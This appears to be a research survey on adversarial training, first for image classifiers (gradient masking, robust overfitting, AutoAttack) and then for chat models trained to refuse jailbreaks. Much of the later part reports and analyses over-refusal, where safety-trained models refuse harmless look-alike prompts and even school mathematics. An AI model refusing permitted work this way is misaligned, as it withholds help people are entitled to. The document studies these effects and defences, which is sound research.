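If the pixel gradient that PGD follows is a poor guide, PGD misses damaging alterations, and the network looks more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking. In the simplest case, the network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

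GAIRAT probably causes the opposite problem, too little confidence. Once the network classifies an image correctly through every attack step, the image's weight is close to zero, so training does little to widen the right class's lead. Suppose the right class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8, and the other eight classes 0. Softmax gives the rival a probability of 0.17 and the other eight a total of 0.62. An attack that raises the cross-entropy loss pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability, so only 22% of the push goes to the rival. If the attacker first multiplies every logit by 10, the rival gets 99.7% of the push.

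In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits of a GAIRAT network by 10. This does not change the predicted class, but it cut accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack from 53.8% to 43.9% at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial training was weakest against the unscaled attack, with 46.7% accuracy, so GAIRAT was about three points less robust than the method it was meant to improve. They attribute the drop to stronger gradients, but PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a better direction is the likelier reason. They also point out that running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so giving the attack more steps, a common check for gradient masking, would have missed the problem.

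AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that makes such mistakes less likely. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a ratio of differences between logits that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Square Attack uses no gradients, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) considers AutoAttack scores unlikely to be inflated by masking.

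GAIRAT loses most of its advantage under AutoAttack. A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, lists 59.64% robust accuracy for a GAIRAT network trained with extra images. An earlier method, which introduced those images, scored 59.53% with the same network design. GAIRAT was also tested against slightly smaller perturbations, up to 7.9/255 instead of 8/255, so there is no good evidence that the weighting helped.

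### Weaker attacks and softer targets

The other group of methods makes hard images easier to fit. Friendly adversarial training, which shares several authors with GAIRAT, stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. Formally, it looks for the altered image with the lowest loss among those that the network gets wrong by at least a set margin. The network misclassifies hard images early in the attack, so they are altered only mildly, while easy images get the full attack.

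This improved accuracy on unaltered images, as the table above shows, but not under attack. Under the 20-step attack, accuracy was slightly lower than with PGD training, and under the stronger attack it was five points lower. The network also overfitted. By the end of training, its accuracy under the 20-step attack had fallen from 51.2% to 46.8%, almost the same as the final accuracy with PGD training.

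Instance-adaptive adversarial training gives each image its own perturbation budget, which grows while the network classifies the attacked image correctly and shrinks when it fails. Liu and colleagues found that hard images ended up with smaller budgets. If a class boundary lies 3/255 from an image, a budget of 2/255 lets the network fit the image without moving the boundary. This avoids memorisation but leaves the image undefended against a test attack of the usual size.

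Self-adaptive training changes the targets instead. It starts with the official label and gradually mixes in the network's own predictions:

new target = ρ × old target + (1 − ρ) × prediction

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the network keeps assigning a probability of 0.3 to the right class of a hard image. The target for that class falls from 1 to 0.54 after ten updates and 0.39 after twenty. The gradient on its logit, which is the prediction minus the target, shrinks from −0.7 to −0.24 and then −0.09. For an easy image with a prediction of 0.95, the target barely moves. Liu and colleagues confirmed that networks trained this way match the adapted targets of hard images much more often than the original labels, while the difference is small for easy images.

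Lee and colleagues compared several such methods on CIFAR-10. They used adaptive auto attack, an efficient alternative to AutoAttack:

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 51.8% |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 52.8% |
| PGD with self-adaptive targets | 52.9% |
| PGD with labels softened by difficulty | 54.0% |
| The same, with parameters averaged over training | 55.9% |

Softer targets gave real but modest gains. Averaging the parameters, which treats all images alike, added nearly as much again.

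Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite of GAIRAT, with weights proportional to the probability that the network gives the right class under attack. They applied these weights to a form of adversarial training that saves computation by reusing each image's alteration from the previous epoch. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.5% for the original method, 46.2% with the new weights and 51.2% with adaptive targets. The first figure comes from RobustBench, so the runs may differ in other ways, but the targets seem to matter much more than the weights.

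### Evidence against images with small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They noticed that networks trained with small budgets, which do not overfit, have small losses on most of their training images, while networks trained with large budgets have a mixture of small and large losses. Either the small-loss or the large-loss images could cause the overfitting, so they removed each group in turn from PGD training at 8/255.

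Removing large-loss images from about epoch 100 onward, just before overfitting normally begins, did not stop robust accuracy from falling substantially. Removing small-loss images from the start eliminated the overfitting. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with a larger network.

Yu and colleagues then separated the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. They suggest that as the network gets more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some images, and that training on those images does harm.

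The removal test drops an image from training whenever its loss is below a threshold, so training does not directly lower that loss any further. This amounts to early stopping for each image separately. The result therefore shows that close fitting is harmful, but does not establish that small-loss images are worse to fit than others. Comparing the two small-loss groups gives better evidence, because the network fits the images in both groups closely.

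Removing images also shrinks the dataset, so Yu and colleagues proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT). It trains normally on images with a loss above a threshold, 1.5 for CIFAR-10, and raises the loss of the rest. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the right class a probability of 0.22. The "small-loss" images below the threshold therefore include many that the network still gets wrong under attack.

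One version of MLCAT multiplies each small loss by 1.5 divided by its current value. The gradient on the right class's logit grows by the same factor:

| Probability of the right class | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with loss scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.49 |

The push thus gets stronger as the network improves. Yu and colleagues say that this prevents fitting because it acts like a learning rate that is too high for the network to settle. The other version shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the small losses, then calculates the training gradient from there. It resembles an earlier method, adversarial weight perturbation, that does this for all images. The results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 were:

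| Training | PGD, best point | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.3% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Weight perturbation, all images | 55.5% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.5% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Loss scaling looks better than PGD training under one attack and is far worse under the other. Yu and colleagues say this does not matter because they designed that version of loss scaling only to test the cause of overfitting. But a network that starts at 28% has less robustness to lose, so its small decline only weakly supports their explanation. Loss scaling gives more weight to the images that GAIRAT ignores, yet both methods make networks look more robust under a PGD attack than they are. This may be because both keep the network from becoming confident about images it already classifies correctly.

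The weight-perturbation version does improve robustness, but perturbing the weights for all images accounts for 1.9 of the 2.7 points gained at peak robustness and almost all of the reduction in overfitting. Singling out small-loss images adds only 0.8 points.

### One image with both kinds of loss

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they measure loss at different times. Liu and colleagues rank an image by its average loss over the whole of training, while Yu and colleagues use its current loss. A network can struggle with an image for 100 epochs and then memorise it. Here is an invented loss curve for such an image, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150:

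| Epoch | Loss under attack | Probability of the right class | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 125 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 151–200 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

If the hard image's loss falls steadily between epochs 100 and 150, it averages 1.70 over all 200 epochs. An easy image's loss averages 0.40 if it is 0.6 up to epoch 100 and 0.2 afterwards. Liu and colleagues would put these images near opposite ends of their ranking, but from epoch 125 both losses are below MLCAT's threshold. The hard image then belongs to the group that Yu and colleagues found most harmful, those whose loss became small after the learning rate dropped.

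At epoch 100 this image still has a large loss, so removing large-loss images then should have prevented the damage it does, but Yu and colleagues found that substantial overfitting remained. Images of middling difficulty may explain this. If an image has a loss of 1.3 at epoch 100, the network gives the right class a probability of only 0.27. The network can still memorise that image later, but any cut-off above 1.3 would leave it in the training set. This would fit the late fall in loss on Liu and colleagues' fourth-hardest group.

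The sizes of the effects also indicate that the very hardest images are probably only part of the cause of the overfitting. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest fifth of the images, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points, whereas PGD training lost 5.9 points to overfitting in the table above. This comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ. A direct test would check how many of the images whose losses became small after epoch 100 also rank as hard by their average loss.

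The gradient on the hard image is largest during the first 100 epochs, when robust test accuracy is still improving. It shrinks as the network memorises the image and robust test accuracy starts to fall. Reducing the weight on the images with the largest current loss would therefore act mostly too early. Softer targets suit the problem better because they limit how far the loss on an image can fall.

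Overfitting can also disappear without any reweighting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the usual attack on the cross-entropy loss with one that tries each wrong class separately and keeps the most successful result. An 18-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10 was about as robust at the end of training as at its best point. The images and their weights stayed the same, so this result is hard to explain only by which images a network trains on.

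### Where robust accuracy now stands

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys RobustBench models. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier it lists gets 75.3% of test images right under AutoAttack at 8/255. Without an attack, that classifier gets 93.6% right, about six points less than the best ordinary classifier. The 98 models in this category average 53.4% robust accuracy.

Most of the progress seems to come from synthetic images and larger networks. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare networks trained with different numbers of images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator:

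| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 200 | 55.3% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 800 | 64.0% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 2,400 | 67.3% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 2,000 | 70.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 71.3% |

Accuracy rose by almost nine points with the first million synthetic images, even though the network was smaller. Training also lasted longer, but without the extra images, longer training normally worsens overfitting. Huang and colleagues call synthetic data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their own addition trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. It raised accuracy by 2.4 points without synthetic images, but by only 0.7 points, from 71.3% to 72.0%, in the strongest setting.

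Adjusting the influence of individual images adds much less, especially to a strong baseline. Lee and colleagues softened labels by difficulty, which added only about half a point when combined with weight perturbation or extra unlabelled images. Liu and colleagues raised a robust network's AutoAttack accuracy from 52.0% to 55.5% by fine-tuning it on additional images for five epochs. Accuracy reached 57.0% when they also gave hard images less weight and penalized the network for changing its predictions on altered images.

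Small networks trained without extra data show a similar pattern. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that blends parameters from successive epochs, and reports 48.8% for an 18-layer network. That is only 0.4 points above the best of four earlier methods, two of which reweight images.

It is less clear why synthetic images help so much. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that they are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason they help. A larger supply of easy images might make the network memorise hard ones less, but nobody has shown that this explains the gains. Quality still seems to matter for scaling, because according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), poor synthetic images limit how much a network gains from more of them.

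The same paper cites an estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much data and computation developers use. This is partly because some alterations within the budget change an image enough to fool people too. The original label is no longer clearly right for those images, so a larger network should not be expected to learn it.

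## Refusal training on the jailbreak prompts a model fails most

Chat models can learn a good deal from their hardest adversarial examples, though other behaviour may suffer, whereas image classifiers seem to gain little from theirs except memorised answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that puts a harmful request in a story, a role or some other framing to get the model to answer what it would normally refuse. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two small Llama models on the jailbreaks each one failed most often. Both models then resisted nearly all new jailbreaks of the same kind, but they also refused most harmless prompts written in that style.

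### Scoring prompts by the model's own failures

Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes. For each prompt they sampled 64 rollouts from the model they were going to train. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its rollouts that at least two of three automated judges called harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results were:

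| Harmful rollouts out of 64 | Prompts | Used for training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,607 | No, because there was no failure to correct |
| 1 to 63 | 2,388 | Yes |
| All | 5 | No, because there was no safe answer to copy |

The training used SFT on the model's own safe answers, with one picked at random from the safe rollouts for each prompt. This required at least one safe rollout per prompt, so the five prompts at the top of the scale had to be removed. The model could learn least from these prompts under this method, just as reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a success that never happens. Gupta and colleagues suggest a different method that might still work, in which a safer model writes the answer and the target model puts it in its own words.

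Dropping five prompts can hardly have changed the results, but it means the study covers hard examples the model could learn. Even on a prompt it failed 80% of the time, the model had already given about 13 safe answers.

Many of the "hard" prompts were also not very hard for the model. The main run used the hardest half of the usable prompts, which starts at a failure rate of only about 9%, or 6 rollouts in 64. Nearly two thirds of the prompts in that half had failure rates below 40%, so the model usually handled them safely. Gupta and colleagues concede that they chose the halfway cut-off after looking at the distribution.

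They did not measure gradients, but the failure rates allow a rough estimate. Let h be the model's failure rate on a prompt. Averaged over all the safe answers the model might give, the SFT gradient equals the gradient of −log(1 − h). If a single logit decides between a safe answer and a harmful one, the gradient on that logit has size h. The gradient is therefore zero for a prompt the model never fails, and about nine times as large for a prompt it fails 80% of the time as for one it fails 9% of the time.

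Judging by the published distribution, h averages roughly 0.38 in the hardest half of the usable prompts and 0.21 over all of them, so the hardest half would supply about nine tenths of the total push. The true per-example gradients could be quite different, because the wording of each sampled answer also contributes to the gradient.

### The five training sets and their results

Gupta and colleagues trained one run on the hardest half of the usable jailbreak prompts and another on a random half of the same pool. A control run used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, paired with the model's own answers. Two further runs alternated each set of jailbreak prompts one to one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. These mixed runs were twice as long, so they had a longer control run. All the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and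 leaves the original parameters unchanged.

These are the results for the 8B model on new prompts. The first two columns of figures use WildJailbreak, and the last uses ordinary harmless prompts from a second collection, WildGuardMix:

| Training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
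| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Longer control | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest half of the prompts cut attack success by more than four fifths but nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless look-alikes. Both effects were larger on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where attack success fell from 20.1% to 1.1% and refusal of look-alikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0%. That model also refused 55.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, up from 5.1%.

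The models learned a general rule that was too broad. Attack success fell on prompts outside the training set, so they did not simply memorise their hard examples, whereas the classifiers seem to have memorised theirs. Fine-tuning alone does not explain why the rule was too broad, since the control run raised refusal of look-alikes by only 10 points on the 8B model.

### Hardness or one-sided data

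Training on the random half raised refusal of look-alikes by 56 points on the 8B model, compared with 61 for the hardest half. The 3B model refused 91.4% of look-alikes after training on the random half, slightly more than after training on the hardest half. Selecting for hardness was therefore not the main cause. One-sided training data is a likelier cause, because nearly every safe answer to a jailbreak is presumably a refusal or a deflection, and a model can fit the data by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

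But the model had failed every prompt in the random half at least once, so those prompts were not easy. A better test would be to train the model on refusals of the 2,607 prompts it never failed. If refusals of harmless look-alikes rose just as much, the increase would not depend on how hard the training prompts were.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide some of this evidence in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, because they trained on harmful prompts without selecting for difficulty. They had GPT-4o rewrite each training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a question about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them lawfully. An "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version altered to refuse very little, refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before training and all of them after SFT on the harmful prompts alone. After SFT, it also refused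 96.4% of looser rewrites that dropped several of the original details.

One-sided data can produce over-refusal even when the examples aren't selected for difficulty. DPO had the opposite effect on the models that learned to prefer one refusal to another, making them more willing to comply. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, also from 2026, looks for the mechanism of over-refusal in the gradients.

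### Mixing in harmless look-alikes

Hardness did matter once the data included both kinds of prompt. In the mixed runs on the 8B model, training on the hardest half led to a lower attack success rate than training on a random half (5.1% against 7.9%), but a much higher refusal rate on look-alikes (49.0% against 30.0%). The 3B model showed the same pattern in both attack success (3.4% against 6.8%) and refusal of look-alikes (66.2% against 52.4%).

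Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learns finer distinctions from the random half because it includes easier prompts. A simpler explanation is that harder prompts push the model more strongly towards refusal, while the opposing push from harmless prompts starts at the same strength. By the estimate above, a harmless prompt pushes towards answering in proportion to how often the model refuses it. The 8B model refused in 17.5% of its rollouts on the harmless candidates, but Gupta and colleagues dropped the 9% of prompts that it refused all four times, which leaves a refusal rate of about 9% on the rest. The push towards answering therefore starts at about 0.09, compared with a push towards refusal of 0.21 from the random half and 0.38 from the hardest half. The push towards answering grows as the model refuses more harmless prompts, and the two should balance at a higher refusal rate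 when the adversarial prompts are harder.

If this is right, changing the mixing ratio could have much the same effect as changing the hardness. Random jailbreaks with fewer harmless prompts might also end up near 5% attack success and 49% refusal. Gupta and colleagues tried only the one-to-one ratio, so their results do not show whether hard prompts improve the trade-off between attack success and refusal or only reach a different point on it. The filter also removed the harmless prompts that the model most needed to learn to answer.

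Mixing still helps. It undid more than half of the added refusals of look-alikes for the hardest half and most of them for the random half, but it raised attack success by 3 to 5 points. With mixing, the run on the random half refused about as many look-alikes as the longer control.

The benefits were smaller on WildGuardMix. With mixing, the model trained on the hardest half refused 51.2% of look-alikes and the model trained on the random half refused 39.8%, up from 20.2% before training. Attacks succeeded 2.9% and 4.4% of the time, respectively, compared with 3.2% before training. Mixing therefore erased nearly all of the safety gain for the hardest half, and for the random half it erased the whole gain and left the model more vulnerable than before training. These results contradict Gupta and colleagues' statement that the mixed models' attack success stays well below the original's on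 all three safety tests.

The study covers only two small models from one family, all the adversarial training prompts come from one collection, and each setting seems to have had a single run. Automated judges did all the scoring. One of them, WildGuard, both picked the harmless answers for training and counted the refusals at test time, so any quirks in its judgements could favour the mixed runs.

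### Which harmless prompts to use

Gupta and colleagues chose look-alikes because ordinary harmless prompts are not where over-refusal happens, but they did not test a mix with ordinary prompts. Xue and colleagues did something close to this. They combined SFT on harmful prompts with either about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, or just 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful training prompts. The first column of figures below is the refusal rate on the hard part of OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful:

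| Model | Harmless training data | Refusal on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusal of school mathematics | Attack success on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | No training | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| | 22,000 general | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| | 248 matched | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, uncensored | No training | 10.4% | 0% | 90.7% |
| | 22,000 general | 99.6% | 30.4% | 0.5% |
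| | 248 matched | 51.6% | 0% | 4.9% |

Strangely, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. The general data may have had too little weight in that run, which would make the matched data look better than they are. But matched data also did better when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The model with general data then refused no mathematics but still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 57.1% with matched data. A few hundred well-chosen prompts evidently reduce these refusals more than thousands of unrelated ones do.

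However, attack success on SORRY-Bench was higher with the matched prompts in every comparison, by 4 to 7 points with SFT and by 17 points with reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues also tried harmless prompts that were less similar to the harmful ones. On everyday chat prompts, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while attack success fell from 8% to about 4%.

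The weight on the harmless data also matters. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train a model to keep refusing harmful prompts after they remove the internal signals it currently uses to refuse. Their harmless data include 200 prompts from XSTest, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When the harmless data had no weight, Gemma 2 2B answered only 40.8% of harmless test prompts. When they had twice the weight of the harmful data, it answered 94.5%, and attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. This is a much better trade-off than Gupta and colleagues got from mixing, although the methods and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

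### Other training on a model's failures

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a similar downside in a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept only the jailbreaks that the model answered despite refusing the same request without the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 prompts depending on the model. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak as it had responded to the plain request. This provides a safe answer even for a jailbreak that the model always fails, so the method could have used the five prompts that Gupta and colleagues had to drop.

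Attack success on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model answered substantially fewer harmless look-alikes. A gentler version, which matches the model's internal activations instead of its words, had little or no such cost but blocked far fewer jailbreaks:

| Training target | Average attack success, two tests | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the plain refusal | 5.7% | 75.5% |
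| The activations on the plain request | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The last column is based on fewer than 200 prompts. Irpan and colleagues expected mixing in suitable harmless data to solve the problem, but they left it out to compare the methods in isolation.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates even more on failures. Its reinforcement learning method trains one model both to write jailbreaks and to defend against them. The method stores the model's failures and replays them until the model handles them well enough, favouring those with the lowest rewards and those it has seldom revisited. A jailbreak that the model never learns to refuse would stay in the store indefinitely. Replay does seem to improve safety. On Qwen 2.5 7B, six kinds of attack succeeded 1.3% to 3.0% of the time with replay and 4.3% to 5.8% without it.

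The trained models refused about 25% of OR-Bench prompts, a lower rate than with any of the four other defences compared. Wang and colleagues do not give the rate before training or the rate without replay, so the effect of replaying hard failures on over-refusal is unknown. The rate probably rose with training. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports refusal rates of 0.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 11.1% for Llama 3 8B on harmless OR-Bench prompts, though with different judges.

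Careful selection can also reduce the number of training examples needed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples reduced attack success about as much as all 40,000 examples in its WildJailbreak training set. Given the results of Gupta and colleagues, anyone using such a selection should also check how the model responds to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

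### Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training of a language model usually alters the numbers that represent the text inside the model, because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. An inner step searches for an alteration that makes a harmful answer likely, and an outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. Another term in the loss normally keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to what they were before this training.

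*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on Llama 3 8B. The original model answered 66% of harmless XSTest prompts, and the four adversarially trained versions answered 44% to 46%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than three points, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change. Protecting ordinary conversations did not preserve answers to harmless prompts that look harmful, which agrees with what Xue and colleagues found for general instructions.

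Hu and colleagues also compared hard and easy prompts at the same level of over-refusal, which the mixed runs above did not do. They had a language model generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, then trained one model on the 16 prompts per behaviour most likely to produce the harmful answer and another on the 16 least likely. The least effective prompts failed even against the undefended model, much like the 2,607 prompts that Gupta and colleagues left out. When both trained models answered the same share of harmless prompts, the one trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of attacks and the other resisted 39%. A model trained on only one effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%.

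This is the best evidence that training on hard prompts is worth the extra refusals it causes. But the test attacks came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, so the advantage may be smaller against other attacks.

The size of the cost varies between models. Coalson and Hong tested two common forms of adversarial training, one that alters the input representations (CAT) and one that alters activations deeper in the network (LAT). The table gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered:

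| Model | Before training | CAT | LAT | Coalson and Hong's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 18% | 60% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94% | 58% | 86% | 96% |

These figures come from 50 prompts and a keyword search for refusals. They are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who started from 66% for the same Llama model. The training data for Coalson and Hong's own method also included other XSTest prompts, an advantage the earlier methods presumably lacked. The method's high scores are therefore partly further evidence for mixing look-alikes into the training data.

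*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five methods raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 10.0% to between 19.5% and 38.4%, with far smaller rises in percentage points for Mistral 7B. But in the reported figures, each of the four earlier methods multiplies the starting refusal rate by the same factor on all three models tested, to within rounding. The factor is 3.86 for one method and 3.00 for another. Separate measurements would almost never agree so closely, so the figures for these four methods deserve little weight until someone explains the match.

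### Whether safety has to cost helpfulness

A trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones within one training method does not necessarily hold across models. Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and complying with 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata 7B, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, with rates of 40.7% and 11.7%.

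With only 21 models, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. The models also differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison cannot show what more refusal training would do to any one of them. Resisting jailbreaks is also harder than refusing the requests in these benchmarks. The untrained Qwen 2.5 7B that did so well on OR-Bench complied with 39% to 95% of the jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues tried, depending on the type of attack.

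## Why refusal gradients spill over to harmless requests and miss later tokens

One-sided data explains much of the over-refusal described above, but models still refuse some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones even when the training data includes helpful answers to such prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to gradient concentration across directions. Refusal examples push the parameters in similar directions, which also makes refusals more likely on harmless prompts that sound risky. A second weakness of refusal training is that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, most likely because the later tokens get too little gradient of the right kind.

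### A few directions hold most of the gradient

Chen and colleagues calculated the gradient of the SFT loss for each of 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They stacked the gradients into a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per trainable parameter, then applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the direction that captures the most squared length, summed over all the rows, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction comes with a singular value σ, and σ² is the squared length it captures. The cumulative explained ratio (CER) is the share that the top k directions capture:

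CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all the σ²)

Suppose four examples have the gradients (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1) on three parameters. Their squared lengths add up to 68. The first parameter's direction accounts for 64 of this, so CER(1) is 0.94. If we subtract the average gradient, (4, 0, 0), the remainder splits evenly between the other two directions and CER(1) drops to 0.5, so the high ratio came entirely from the component that all four gradients share.

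For 200 gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another, CER(10) would be 0.05. These are the values for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Prompts | Answers | CER(10) | CER(10) without the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Helpful | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Harmless | Refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmful | Refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Chen and colleagues used the same 200 refusals in both refusal groups, shuffling them at random among the harmless prompts. Replacing helpful answers with refusals accounts for more than half of the ratio's rise from 0.29 to 0.78. Much of the concentration therefore comes from repetitive refusal text. Most of that contribution comes from the average gradient, which the examples share. Without it, the replacement raises the ratio by only 0.08.

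Harmful prompts have an additional effect that the refusal text does not explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals, but it may arise because harmful prompts resemble one another more than harmless ones do. Testing a fourth group, harmful prompts with helpful answers, would help distinguish these explanations, and would only require calculating gradients, without training the model on those examples.

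It is also hard to tell from the ratio which examples supply the gradient. Each example is weighted by the squared length of its gradient, so a few very long gradients could raise the ratio. Chen and colleagues did not sort the prompts by difficulty, so their result applies to refusal examples in general, not to hard ones specifically.

### How a repeated opening aligns the gradients

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows why repetitive refusals have similar gradients. Let h be the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and W(v) the output vector of token v. If the refusal starts with token r, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to h is

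gradient = −W(r) + Σ p(v) W(v)

The sum over the vocabulary is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. It varies from prompt to prompt, while the −W(r) term is the same for every prompt. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pulls its hidden state towards the output vector for "I", regardless of the prompt.

Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is the reciprocal of CER(1). For a matrix that records only which token each refusal starts with, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 5 if refusals are split equally among five openings. The model's predictions and the output vectors also affect the gradients, so varied openings need not spread the gradients by the same factor. It would still be easy to test whether varying the openings reduces over-refusal, which Chen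 and colleagues did not do.

### How a refusal step reaches a harmless prompt

A push that all refusals share does no harm by itself. It causes over-refusal if it favours the refusal over the helpful answer on a harmless prompt x. Chen and colleagues define a refusal margin:

m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(helpful answer | x)

Let g_ref and g_help be the gradients of the losses on the two answers, and ḡ the average gradient of the harmful examples. By the interference rule, a small step on the harmful examples changes the margin by

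change in m ≈ η (g_ref − g_help) · ḡ

The paper splits the inner product into a part A from the refusal directions (the top ten from the SVD) and a part R from all the other directions. According to its Proposition 1, a small enough step raises the margin if A is greater than |R|.

For a small example, let the first number in each pair be the component along a single refusal direction and the second the component along everything else:

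- ḡ = (4, 1)
- g_ref = (3, 1)
- g_help = (1, 2)

The difference g_ref − g_help is (2, −1), so A = 8 and R = −1. With η = 0.01, one step raises the margin by 0.07, and ten such steps would double the odds of the refusal against the helpful answer. One step raises the log-probability of the refusal by 0.13 and that of the helpful answer by 0.06. A model can therefore drift towards refusing a harmless prompt even though no step has made the helpful answer less likely.

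The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chen and colleagues checked it on 200 held-out look-alikes after each of five epochs, and it held for 70% to 84% of them across three models. The predicted margin changes had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37 with the changes after an actual step.

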